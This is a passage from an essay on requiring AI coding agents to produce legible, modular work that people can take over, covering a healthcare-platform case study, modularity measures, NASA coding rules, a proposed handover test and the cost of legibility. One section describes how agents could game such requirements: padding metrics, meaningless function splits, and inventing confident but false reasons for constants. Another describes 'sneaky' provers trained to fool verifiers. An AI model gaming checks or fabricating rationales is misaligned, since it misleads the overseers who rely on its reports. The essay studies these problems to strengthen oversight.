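The right-hand column applies only if companies still employ people who can program and write proofs. Kulveit and colleagues predict disinvestment that would make this less likely.

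### A healthcare platform whose operator could not have written it

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case that required combining several of these substitutes. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and note-taking support. She could not have written it herself, and she could not realistically control it by reading the code. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

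She described each feature and approved a plan before the agent started. Each change then had to pass tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation. She tried it on a private copy of the system before deciding whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she also consulted models from several companies. The agents had no access to the practice's real data. A rulebook carried lessons from one session to the next.

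"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had the failures that the tests targeted recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests caught them, which would have exposed the useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside sources of security guidance and legal requirements that nobody had consulted when compiling the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. This is impressive for someone in her position, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure, and the models may have learned the public guidance during training.

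The worst failures were in parts she could not see by using the platform. Several monitors checked that steps of the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without triggering an alarm. A report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 10 of 100 checks had silently stopped and the other 90 had passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed, and its repeated attempts to repair the job disrupted the service.

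More reviewing agents would not necessarily have caught these problems, because the agents that built and reviewed the platform came from the same family of Claude models and may have had the same blind spots. The operator also had to judge what each reviewer had looked at. She could ask whether anyone had restored a backup without understanding the code, but she had to know that she should ask.

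The study covers one operator, who helped design the process being studied, and it includes no comparison group or handover. If she lost access to every coding agent, she could refuse new releases and keep using the current version for a while, but she would need to hire a developer to change it. The tests, rulebook, decision logs and incident records would give that developer a much better start than the code alone.

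## What would a requirement for legible, modular output contain?

A company could require its coding agents to produce work that people can take over, and check this by having people try. Safety-critical projects already limit the size and complexity of code, and programmers have had a good criterion for dividing programs into modules since 1972. Most other parts of such a requirement are proposals, including the most demanding one, a regular handover test.

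Work is legible if a competent person in the field can understand it within a stated time, and modular if its parts interact only through declared interfaces.

### Where to divide a program

Small parts with defined interfaces are not enough. Parnas (1972) showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* by comparing two designs for the same program. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, so that "hide likely changes" also gives "likely changes hide" and "changes hide likely", and then lists all the versions alphabetically.

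In one design, the input, shifting, sorting and output steps are each a module, and a fifth module runs them in order. The modules share tables in memory, so the code in each depends on how those tables are arranged. Parnas thought most programmers would choose this design. He based the other design on a list of decisions that were likely to change, and each module hides one of them from the rest. For example, a storage module holds the text, and other modules can call it to get the third character of a word without depending on how the word is stored.

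Parnas then considered which modules a programmer would have to edit if each decision changed:

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit if each step is a module | Modules to edit if each module hides a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All of them | Storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All of them | Storage |
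| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting and output | Sorting |

Parnas noted that the two designs could be identical once assembled into runnable form. In that case, testing the running program would not reveal which design was used, so a company that wants the second design has to ask for it and inspect the source code.

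The table is good evidence about these five changes, since readers can check it by following which modules use which data. There is weaker evidence that the second design is easier to understand. Parnas called that his "subjective judgment", and the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. His criterion also requires a forecast of what will change. He got one forecast wrong when he fixed the order of the shifted lines in an interface. He later called this a design error, because it ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted.

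### How far a change can spread

Propagation cost is the share of component pairs in which a change to the first component can affect the second, directly or indirectly. Each two components count as two pairs, one in each direction, because a change to the approval code may affect the payment code but not the other way around. Five components therefore form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs.

Suppose that a payment system has five components, and that each one after the first reads the internal data of the one before it:

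records → approvals → payments → refunds → reports

Only four pairs of components have a direct link, but a new format for the records may force a change to approvals, which may force a change to payments, and so on. A change to records can reach four other components, a change to approvals three, a change to payments two and a change to refunds one. The propagation cost is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 20 = 50%.

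Now a developer adds an interface between approvals and payments, a function that returns the time when somebody approved an invoice. As long as the function keeps doing this, the approvals component can store its data in any way. Changes to records now reach only approvals. Changes to payments reach refunds and reports, and changes to refunds reach reports. The cost falls to (1 + 2 + 1) / 20 = 20%. An interface between refunds and reports would have reduced it only to 30%, so it matters where the developer puts it.

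*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) applied this measure and several others to the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser. The first version of Mozilla, which came from proprietary development, was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux.

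This is encouraging for anyone who inherits a tangled codebase, because it shows that a team can restructure a large existing program. MacCormack and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, and they measured the code's structure, so the results don't show how much faster a newcomer could change it.

The score also depends on what counts as a dependency. A tool that counted every call from one component to another would still report 50% for the payment system after the developer added the interface, because payments still calls approvals. The same tool would find no link between two components that read the same database table but never call each other, although a change to the table's format could break both.

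### Rules that already exist

Some organisations already limit how programmers may write critical code. Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), observed that most coding guidelines contained well over 100 rules and had little effect on what developers did. Tools could rarely check compliance thoroughly, and it was often infeasible for people to check hundreds of thousands of lines by hand. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten strict rules for programs in the language C:

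- simple control flow, without jumps to distant lines or functions that call themselves;
- a fixed upper limit on how often each loop repeats;
- no requests for new memory once the program has started up;
- functions of no more than about 60 lines, so that each fits on a printed page;
- an average of at least two assertions per function, which are checks for conditions that should never occur;
- variables that as little of the program as possible can use;
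- checks on the inputs and results of functions;
- little use of the preprocessor, which rewrites the text of a program before compilation;
- little use of pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses;
- no compiler warnings, and a daily check with at least one code analysis tool.

Some of these rules would help a person who takes over the code. A short function is easier to understand, and if fewer lines can alter a variable, a maintainer has fewer places to look when its value is wrong. Other rules mainly help analysis tools. For example, Holzmann would have developers rewrite code that triggers a false warning. His evidence is thin, since he reports "encouraging results" from experimental use at JPL but gives no figures.

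NASA also limits complexity. NASA's *SWE-220* requires safety-critical components to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower. This is the count of independent paths that the structural erosion score also uses:

complexity = E − N + 2

N is the number of steps in a diagram of the code, and E is the number of arrows between them. For a single `if` with two outcomes, the diagram has four steps (the condition, the two outcomes and the point where they rejoin) and four arrows, so the complexity, E − N + 2, is 2. At a complexity of 15, developers need at least 15 tests to cover every independent path.

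A manager can approve a component that exceeds the limit, but must record why. This exception is sensible because a function that looks up the currency of 30 countries may have 30 branches and still be easy to read. NASA cites studies in which the most complex functions tended to contain the most defects. It also states that international standards for road vehicles (ISO 26262) and medical devices (IEC 62304) require coding guidelines that keep complexity low.

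The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have and test exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. This is close to a handover test, but a firm may be able to comply by planning to move to another supplier, without employing anyone who could maintain the software unaided.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This duty may apply to a system that ranks job applicants. But it covers AI systems, not the code or documents they write, and an ordinary payroll program is not an AI system just because a coding agent wrote it.

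### The parts of a possible requirement

A requirement for AI-built software could combine existing rules with several proposals:

| Part | Possible rule | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size limits | A developer can read any module in one working day, and any function over 60 lines needs a written reason | NASA and JPL have used similar limits, but their effect on handovers is unknown |
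| Declared interfaces | Each module states which decision it hides and what other modules may rely on | Parnas's example and the Mozilla redesign support this, but neither shows how fast newcomers work |
| Recorded reasons | Each important rule, limit and exception has a reason and a source, or the entry "unknown" | Practitioners recommend such records but disagree about their value |
| Named people | One person and a deputy can explain each module | Practitioners propose this, without tests of how well it works |
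| Handover test | People regularly repair and change randomly chosen modules without the AI that built them | This is a proposal, though experiments have tested single handovers of small features |

A limit based on reading time is easy to convert into lines of code. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a developer can read 1,600 to 3,200 lines in an eight-hour day, so a cautious limit would be 1,600 lines per module. Requiring a named person to answer for each module also limits the size of the whole program. If one person can answer for five modules, a team of ten can answer for 50, or at most 80,000 lines. Before an agent could add more, it would have to remove something, or the company would have to train more people.

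Applied to the rule that makes invoices wait 26 hours, the requirement might produce this module:

```python
# waiting.py
# Hides: how long money waits after approval
# Reason: the fraud list arrives daily and takes two hours to load
# Source: fraud team's supplier contract, section 4
# Review if: the list starts to arrive at a different interval
# Can explain this module: R. Haddad, deputy M. Lind

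from datetime import timedelta

_WAIT = timedelta(hours=26)

def may_release(approved_at, now):
    """Return True once an approved sum may leave the company."""
    if approved_at is None:
        raise ValueError("Nobody has approved this sum")
    return now - approved_at >= _WAIT
```

Both the payment code and the refund code would call `may_release`, so a manager who wanted a 48-hour wait would need to change only one constant. A manager who wanted 12 hours would learn from the comment that some fraudulent invoices might get through.

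The practitioners whose articles Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed propose similar records. One suggests that developers write down what a change solves, why they chose that approach, which edge cases they know about and what trade-offs they considered. Storey also recommends recording the options a team rejected. This could keep later maintainers from trying them again.

Several of the practitioners propose ways to check that somebody understands the code. One proposal requires at least one person to understand each AI-written change fully before the company uses it, and to explain how it normally works and how it could fail. Another has the agent quiz developers and block a change until they can explain it. A third is a quarterly audit in which a team finds the files that change most often, identifies which ones an AI wrote, and checks whether two engineers can explain each one. Having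 two engineers helps because if their explanations conflict, at least one is wrong.

If managers used an audit like this to rate individual developers, people who feared a bad score might hide what they don't know. For this reason, Tavantzis and colleagues recommend measuring understanding only for whole teams. They leave it to future research to test whether any of these practices work.

### The handover test

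A developer may be able to repeat an agent's explanation of a module without being able to repair it. The handover test checks the repair directly. One version could work like this:

1. The company chooses the kind of handover it wants to test: no AI, a weaker AI that people trust, or a strong AI from another developer. The AI that built the program is unavailable throughout.
2. An outside examiner makes a copy of the system and picks a module at random.
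3. The examiner plants a fault that changes what the module does but still lets the program run. The participants receive only the sort of complaint a user might send, such as "some refunds arrive a day early".
4. The examiner chooses one new feature or other change for the same module, and writes tests for both tasks that the participants can't see.
5. Two developers, whom the examiner picks at random from those who would take over the program, get two working days. They may use every record the project keeps, but can't ask the people named in the module.
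6. They pass if they complete both tasks in time, all the old and hidden tests succeed, and a reviewer finds no new damage.

The company should set the time limit according to how long it could cope with a fault. Two days may be acceptable if the fault delays refunds, but far too long if it affects a hospital's medication records. The company can also choose whether to exclude the named people. Excluding them makes the test harder than many real handovers, but shows whether the records are good enough if those people leave.

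Maintaining software involves both repairing it and adding features. Monte, the software NASA uses to navigate deep-space missions, has about 800,000 lines of code, and people have maintained it for more than 20 years. It receives around 160 defect reports and 150 feature requests a year, according to *Investigating a NASA Cyclomatic Complexity Policy on Maintenance of a Critical System*. A test that included only repairs would leave out about half of these requests.

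A few trials give only a rough estimate of how often developers would pass. If they pass 18 of 20 trials, the pass rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples), so their long-run failure rate might be about 30%. With 90 passes in 100 trials, the interval would narrow to about 83% to 94%. But at one trial a month, even 20 trials would take more than a year and a half, and agents might rewrite much of the code that the early trials covered in that time.

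A company can learn from a failed trial before it has a precise pass rate. If the participants couldn't find out why a limit existed, somebody can look for the reason and record it. If they had to read six other modules to change one, that module's interface probably needs improvement. The trials also give people practice on code they would otherwise never open.

Passing the trial shows that two people could handle one module, but not that the company has enough people for all of them. The two developers share four working days for two tasks, or two days per task. If each of Monte's roughly 310 yearly requests took two days of work, the total would be 620 days, or about three full-time people. In a real handover the company might need those people immediately, and no one would learn from the trials that it employed only two.

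### How agents and companies could defeat the requirement

An agent can meet a numerical limit without making the code easier to read. In the benchmark where agents repeatedly extended their own programs, one `main` function grew to 240 lines with 92 paths, which means it contained 91 decisions. NASA's limit allows 14 decisions per function, so an agent could split the code into seven functions, name them `part_1` to `part_7`, and pass the same bundle of variables through each. Every function would comply, but a person would still have to read them all in order. Another reason for caution is that complexity measures in the CodeThread experiment did not predict whether an agent's later changes would succeed.

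Other measures have similar weaknesses. An agent could lower the measured propagation cost by replacing visible calls with a shared database table. It could also meet a comment quota with comments that merely restate the code. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students had more trouble understanding files with a larger share of comments.

Rules can prevent some of these tricks. Holzmann does not accept an assertion if a tool can prove that it will never fail, so a programmer can't reach the quota by repeatedly checking that 1 equals 1. A rule against a poor division into modules is harder to write. Parnas's first design had small modules and well-defined interfaces, and programmers could have chosen it in good faith.

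The handover test is harder to cheat on because people have to complete the work. But a company that had to pass to keep its licence might want to plant easy faults or tell its developers which module to study. The examiner should therefore come from outside the company and choose the module at random.

Recorded reasons may also be false. If a company requires a reason for every constant, an agent that chose 26 hours arbitrarily may invent a plausible reason. In the review by Tavantzis and colleagues, one practitioner warns that an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason, which is worse than admitting it doesn't know". A maintainer who might have investigated an unexplained rule may leave it alone for years if it comes with an invented reason about a fraud list. Storey similarly warns about explanations that an AI generates after writing the code, because a team can have a complete set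 without understanding anything.

The requirement therefore has to accept "unknown" as an entry. A company could track the share of rules whose reason is unknown, as another practitioner suggests, but an agent under pressure to reduce that share would have the same incentive to invent reasons. It would be safer to require a source outside the code, such as a contract, a law or a message from a named person, and to have somebody check a random sample. A developer could check whether an explanation matches the code by using the explanation to predict what the module will do with a few unusual inputs, and then running the module.

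Even accurate explanations of every module can leave out how the modules interact. Suppose a payment module sends an instruction to a bank connection module and resends it if it gets no reply within 30 seconds. The bank connection module waits up to 40 seconds for the bank and then reports the result. Each module is short and clear and works as described. But on a busy day, when the bank takes 35 seconds to reply, the payment module sends a second instruction and the supplier gets paid twice.

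An interface that lists only function names and data types would not reveal that two modules can together cause a double payment. It would also have to state how long an operation may take, what happens if it fails and whether it is safe to repeat. Even then, a program with 50 modules has 1,225 possible pairs to check (50 × 49 / 2), and some faults involve three or more modules. A handover test that plants every fault inside a single module would never include this kind of double payment, so the examiner should sometimes plant a fault in how two connected modules work together.

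## What would legibility cost in speed and performance?

The main drawback of requiring legible output would be the time it takes people. The extra computing costs little by comparison, and some AI models make fewer mistakes on code that people also find easy to read. The clearest measurements of lost performance come from school mathematics, where one method of training for legibility lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points and a later one lowered it by almost nothing. Nobody knows how much people would lose by insisting on legible solutions to problems they can't solve themselves.

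To keep its agents' work legible, a company could need more developer time to understand what the agents wrote and more computing for the agents to write it. It could also have to reject solutions that work well but that nobody can make legible. For example, if a module makes invoices wait 26 hours, a developer might need ten minutes to learn the rule, and the agent has to write six lines of comments. The company doesn't have to reject anything in this case, because no obscure way of waiting 26 hours works better than the plain one.

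### Time spent on understanding

Suppose developers on a 100-day project spend 60 days writing code and 40 days understanding it (these numbers are invented). If AI makes writing the code ten times as fast, that part takes 6 days.

| What people do | Calculation | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand everything | 100 / (6 + 40) | 2.2-fold |
| Understand everything, in half the time with AI's help | 100 / (6 + 20) | 3.8-fold |
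| Stop trying to understand the code | 100 / 6 | 16.7-fold |

If a 100-day project consists of 60 days of writing code and 40 days of understanding it, an agent that cuts the writing to 6 days raises understanding from 40% of the project to 87% (40 of 46 days). As long as people still have to understand everything at their old speed, even an agent that wrote the code instantly could make the project only 2.5 times as fast. A manager who wants to save more time has little else to cut, so the temptation to skip understanding grows as agents get faster.

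The calculation assumes that AI writes the same amount of code as people would. If the agent's version takes twice as long to understand, the project needs 86 days and AI saves hardly any time. The calculation also assumes that the time to understand the code can be halved, but the agent's explanations did not seem to help the students in Balepur's experiment.

The 16.7-fold figure leaves out the time the company may still need to study the code when something goes wrong. Understanding may also take less than 40% of the time in practice. At the company that doubled its output with AI, reading a typical developer's monthly code would have taken a colleague perhaps 7 to 14 hours, though understanding code takes more than reading it once.

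### What readable layout costs a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The line breaks, spaces and indentation that programmers use to make code easier to read also take up tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short Java program that takes 60 tokens with its usual layout and 47 without that formatting.

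In one experiment, ten models filled in missing sections of programs in four languages. Removing all unnecessary layout cut the code the models had to read by 24.5% on average and hardly changed how often their completions passed the tests. DeepSeek-V3 passed 79.1% of the time with the layout and 80.0% without it. The saving was smaller on a large sample of ordinary source files, at 13% to 15% in Java, C# and C++ and only 4% in Python, which uses indentation to mark blocks of code.

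Writing code without layout was harder for some models. When told to omit it, GPT-4o used 27.2% fewer tokens and did about as well as before in Java, C++ and C#. Gemini 1.5 often removed characters that the program needed, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. Extra training on 50 Java examples fixed this for Java, where Gemini then used 35.9% fewer tokens without a significant loss.

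Removing code's layout saves little money. At the price Pan and colleagues give for GPT-4o, $2.50 per million input tokens, cutting input by 24.5% would save about 61 cents per million. A developer who lost a few minutes to code without line breaks would cost the company more. The company can also have both the savings and readable code, because the researchers built a tool that strips the layout before a model reads the code and restores it for people, in an average of 76 milliseconds per sample.

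Layout is the easiest part of legibility to leave out, because a program can restore it. No tool can recover a meaningful name that an agent shortened to `x`, or the unrecorded reason for a 26-hour wait. Names, comments and decision records also use tokens, but Pan and colleagues did not measure how many.

Improving the structure of code can have bigger drawbacks than improving its layout. In the benchmark where agents repeatedly extended their own programs, tidier code came with roughly four times the cost for Claude Opus 5.5 and fewer passed stages for GPT-5.5. These results don't show that the drawbacks are unavoidable, since an agent trained to write well-structured code might do so without the extra effort.

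### Code that is easier for AI to change

Legible code may save some money later, when an agent has to change it. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,000 Python programs written by people for programming contests. Half scored at least 9 out of 10 on CodeHealth, a rating of how easily people can follow code, and were classed as healthy. AI models then had to make each program more maintainable without changing what it did. A program counted as broken if it failed its contest tests afterwards.

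| Model | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The first five models, all medium-sized, each broke healthy programs about 15% to 30% less often than unhealthy ones. The two Claude systems also did slightly better on healthy code, but those differences could easily be due to chance. They worked on only 1,000 programs, and Claude Code broke just 19 healthy and 26 unhealthy ones. Claude Code's edits were also less risky than the others', since many only renamed variables or tidied the layout, which rarely breaks anything.

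The result doesn't prove that better structure caused the difference. A hard contest problem may lead to a tangled program that would be difficult to change even if it were well written. CodeHealth was only a little better than guessing at predicting which individual programs a model would break. Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the rating. Short contest programs are also quite unlike a company's codebase. In the CodeThread experiment, which used real projects, complexity measures did not predict whether agents would succeed.

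Tidy code has not been shown to help the strongest agents. It is more likely to help weaker models. This matters in a handover where people trust only an older AI, because tidy code would help both the people and that AI. Legibility may also have no downside in some documents, since lawyers rated simplified contracts as enforceable as the originals.

### Legible answers in school mathematics

Training an AI to be legible can make its answers worse. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school math problems such as working out a father's age from his relatives' ages.

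OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to reach correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions got longer and solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less optimised model.

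The researchers then tried to train for accuracy and legibility together. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to check them. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing in its initial training as the prover. The method works in rounds:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem. The researchers know the answers, so they can label every solution correct or incorrect.
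2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it has to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role it has to write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, return both models to their starting state and repeat the process.

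A trick that fooled the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one. The reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role:

- v, if v is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky);
- −v, if v is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
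- −1, if v is zero or negative.

A correct solution from the helpful prover that scores 2 above average earns 2, and an incorrect one with the same score loses 2. But a correct solution that scores below average loses 1. This pushes the prover to write solutions that a weaker model can check, but it can also reduce accuracy, because the prover gets no credit for a correct solution that the verifier scores low.

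In the human test of these solutions and the earlier ones, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later rounds of training, and by the end they did as well as on the starting model's solutions. This is encouraging because the researchers had trained the prover to satisfy a small model, and its solutions became easier for people to check too. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other model.

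Kirchner and colleagues named this gap a "legibility tax". They borrowed the idea from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), an essay on the extra costs of making AI systems do what people want. (Leike was also one of the researchers.)

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured it. People given ten minutes instead of 45 seconds might have coped better with the messy solutions. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. They suspected that their estimate might also be too pessimistic because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, and they suggested giving these jobs to two models.

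### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then stopped changing it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The ordinary translator earned more reward for a convincing text when the solver was right, and lost reward for one when the solver was wrong.

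| System | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both, much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The single prover did far worse than the solver, but Kim and Lee acknowledge that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy a lot. They also used small, old models and did not test the translations on people. Their experiment therefore shows that a translation step can preserve accuracy, but not that people could follow the result. The translator also has to run after the solver, so the system avoids some of the accuracy loss by using more computation.

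Maintaining an artifact is harder than checking a mathematics solution, because a maintainer has to change it repeatedly without breaking the rest, not just decide once whether an answer is right. A translator for programs would also have a harder job, because it would have to preserve everything the program does and not just a final number, including details nobody specified, such as the order in which a payment program lists invoices.

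If an agent writes a fast but incomprehensible program and another AI translates it into clear code, the company would have to decide which version to run. Repairing the clear version has no effect if customers still use the fast one. The company could run the clear version and accept that it is slower, or use a tool that turns the repaired code into a fast program, as compilers already do for human-written code.

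### When a modular product weighs more

Parnas noted that assembling a program into runnable form can remove the boundaries between its modules. In a physical product the boundaries remain, and each module may need its own casing, connectors and fasteners, which take up space and add weight.

Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, compared two pairs of products that do similar jobs. In each pair, one product stays on a desk and the other has to be light and compact and use little power. They took all four products apart and recorded which components connect to each other.

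| Product | Functions per component | Share of possible links between modules that exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desk phone | 4.07 | 13% |
| Mobile phone | 4.64 | 25% |
| Desktop computer | 4.43 | 3% |
| Laptop | 6.00 | 15% |

The portable products were more integrated, meaning their components each did more jobs and their modules had more links to one another. A third measure, based on how widely the connections spread through the product, gave the same result. Hölttä and colleagues note that such products take more effort to redesign when requirements change, because a change to one part is more likely to affect others.

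Aircraft design suggests how much performance might be lost by insisting on modules. In a conventional airliner, the wings provide lift, the fuselage carries passengers and the tail provides control. In Boeing's design for a blended-wing aircraft, one continuous body contributes to all three. Boeing projected that it would weigh 18% less at take-off than a comparable conventional airliner and burn 32% less fuel per seat. These projections were for a concept, and an aircraft in service might save less.

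Two pairs of products from around 2000 are weak evidence for a general rule. They show what designers chose when weight and power mattered, but not how much heavier a more modular laptop would have been. *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products* (Hölttä-Otto and de Weck, 2007), a later article by two of the researchers, also found that products with tight limits on weight or size tend to be rather integrated.

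An integrated product can still be legible. The engineers who designed the laptop could presumably explain what each part of its motherboard did, even if they couldn't change one part without affecting others. Radio-frequency chips designed by AI can be both integrated and unexplained. A rule that required both legibility and small modules might exclude some good designs that people understand.

### Who pays for it

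Suppose two firms offer to build the same payment system, one in 46 days with developers who understand the code, the other in 6 days with developers who don't. The customer can compare prices and try both programs, but can't easily tell whether the developers understand the code. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers can switch to a rival. He cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

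Customers sometimes prefer a product that took extra work to make. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to similarly sized models without that training. In one comparison, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an ordinary model with 175 billion. But those customers noticed the benefit as soon as they used the model, while a company that buys legible code may notice the benefit only years later, if at all.

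This suggests that the main buyers of legible software will be those who expect to maintain it themselves. Getting suppliers to provide it to other customers may take a rule that applies to all competing suppliers. Such a rule would stop careful firms from losing contracts to careless ones, except to foreign rivals who don't have to follow it. Customers would face higher prices or slower updates.

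A firm that decides for itself may have good reason to skip the work of keeping its code legible. Suppose that skipping saves 40 days now, that there is a 10% chance of a handover later, and that studying the code in a hurry would then take 120 days. The expected later study is 12 days, so the firm saves 28 days on average. Skipping is the worse choice only if disruption during a handover would lose the firm more than 280 days of work (28 / 0.1). Disruption to a photo-sharing app might never be that bad, but disruption to a hospital's payroll could be. The firm will also underestimate the harm if suppliers or patients would suffer most of it.

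It therefore makes sense to require legibility only where failure would do serious harm. If a tenth of the code is critical and takes a tenth of the time to understand, the example project needs 6 days of writing and 4 of study. The speed-up is then tenfold, compared with 2.2-fold if people have to understand everything. Leike makes a similar calculation for AI safety research. If that research costs 1% as much as developing a new AI system, making it eleven times as expensive brings it to only 11%. He thinks a cost ten or even a hundred times higher could sometimes be acceptable, because such research doesn't have to compete for customers.

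The saving depends on how much code a company classifies as critical. A company that has to study only its critical code has an incentive to classify as little as possible that way. Critical code may also depend on the rest. If the payment module reads a currency table that nobody considered critical, a mistake in the table will still make the module send the wrong amounts.

### Problems that people can't solve

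All of these measurements concern work that people could do themselves. For work beyond human ability, nobody knows how much a legibility requirement would reduce performance. To measure the loss, researchers would need to compare the best solution overall with the best legible one. When an AI produces a design that no engineer would have thought of, there may be an equally good design that people could understand but that nobody has looked for.

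In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, and it produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, though they could not rule out poorly chosen settings. If people fall that far behind AI systems, training for legibility might fail in the same way. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it is hard to apply to questions that nobody has solved.

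Unlike a fixed small model, people can study for longer, use tools and learn new concepts, and plenty of engineers work with theories they could never have invented. A legibility requirement therefore rules out fewer designs if it allows engineers more time to learn them. A company could ask an agent for its best design without restrictions, then for the best one that two engineers could learn to modify in two days, and then for the best one they could learn to modify in three months. If the three-month design performs nearly as well as the unrestricted one, the company mainly has to pay for training. If it performs much worse, the difference is an estimate of the performance the company would give up by insisting on a design its engineers can change.
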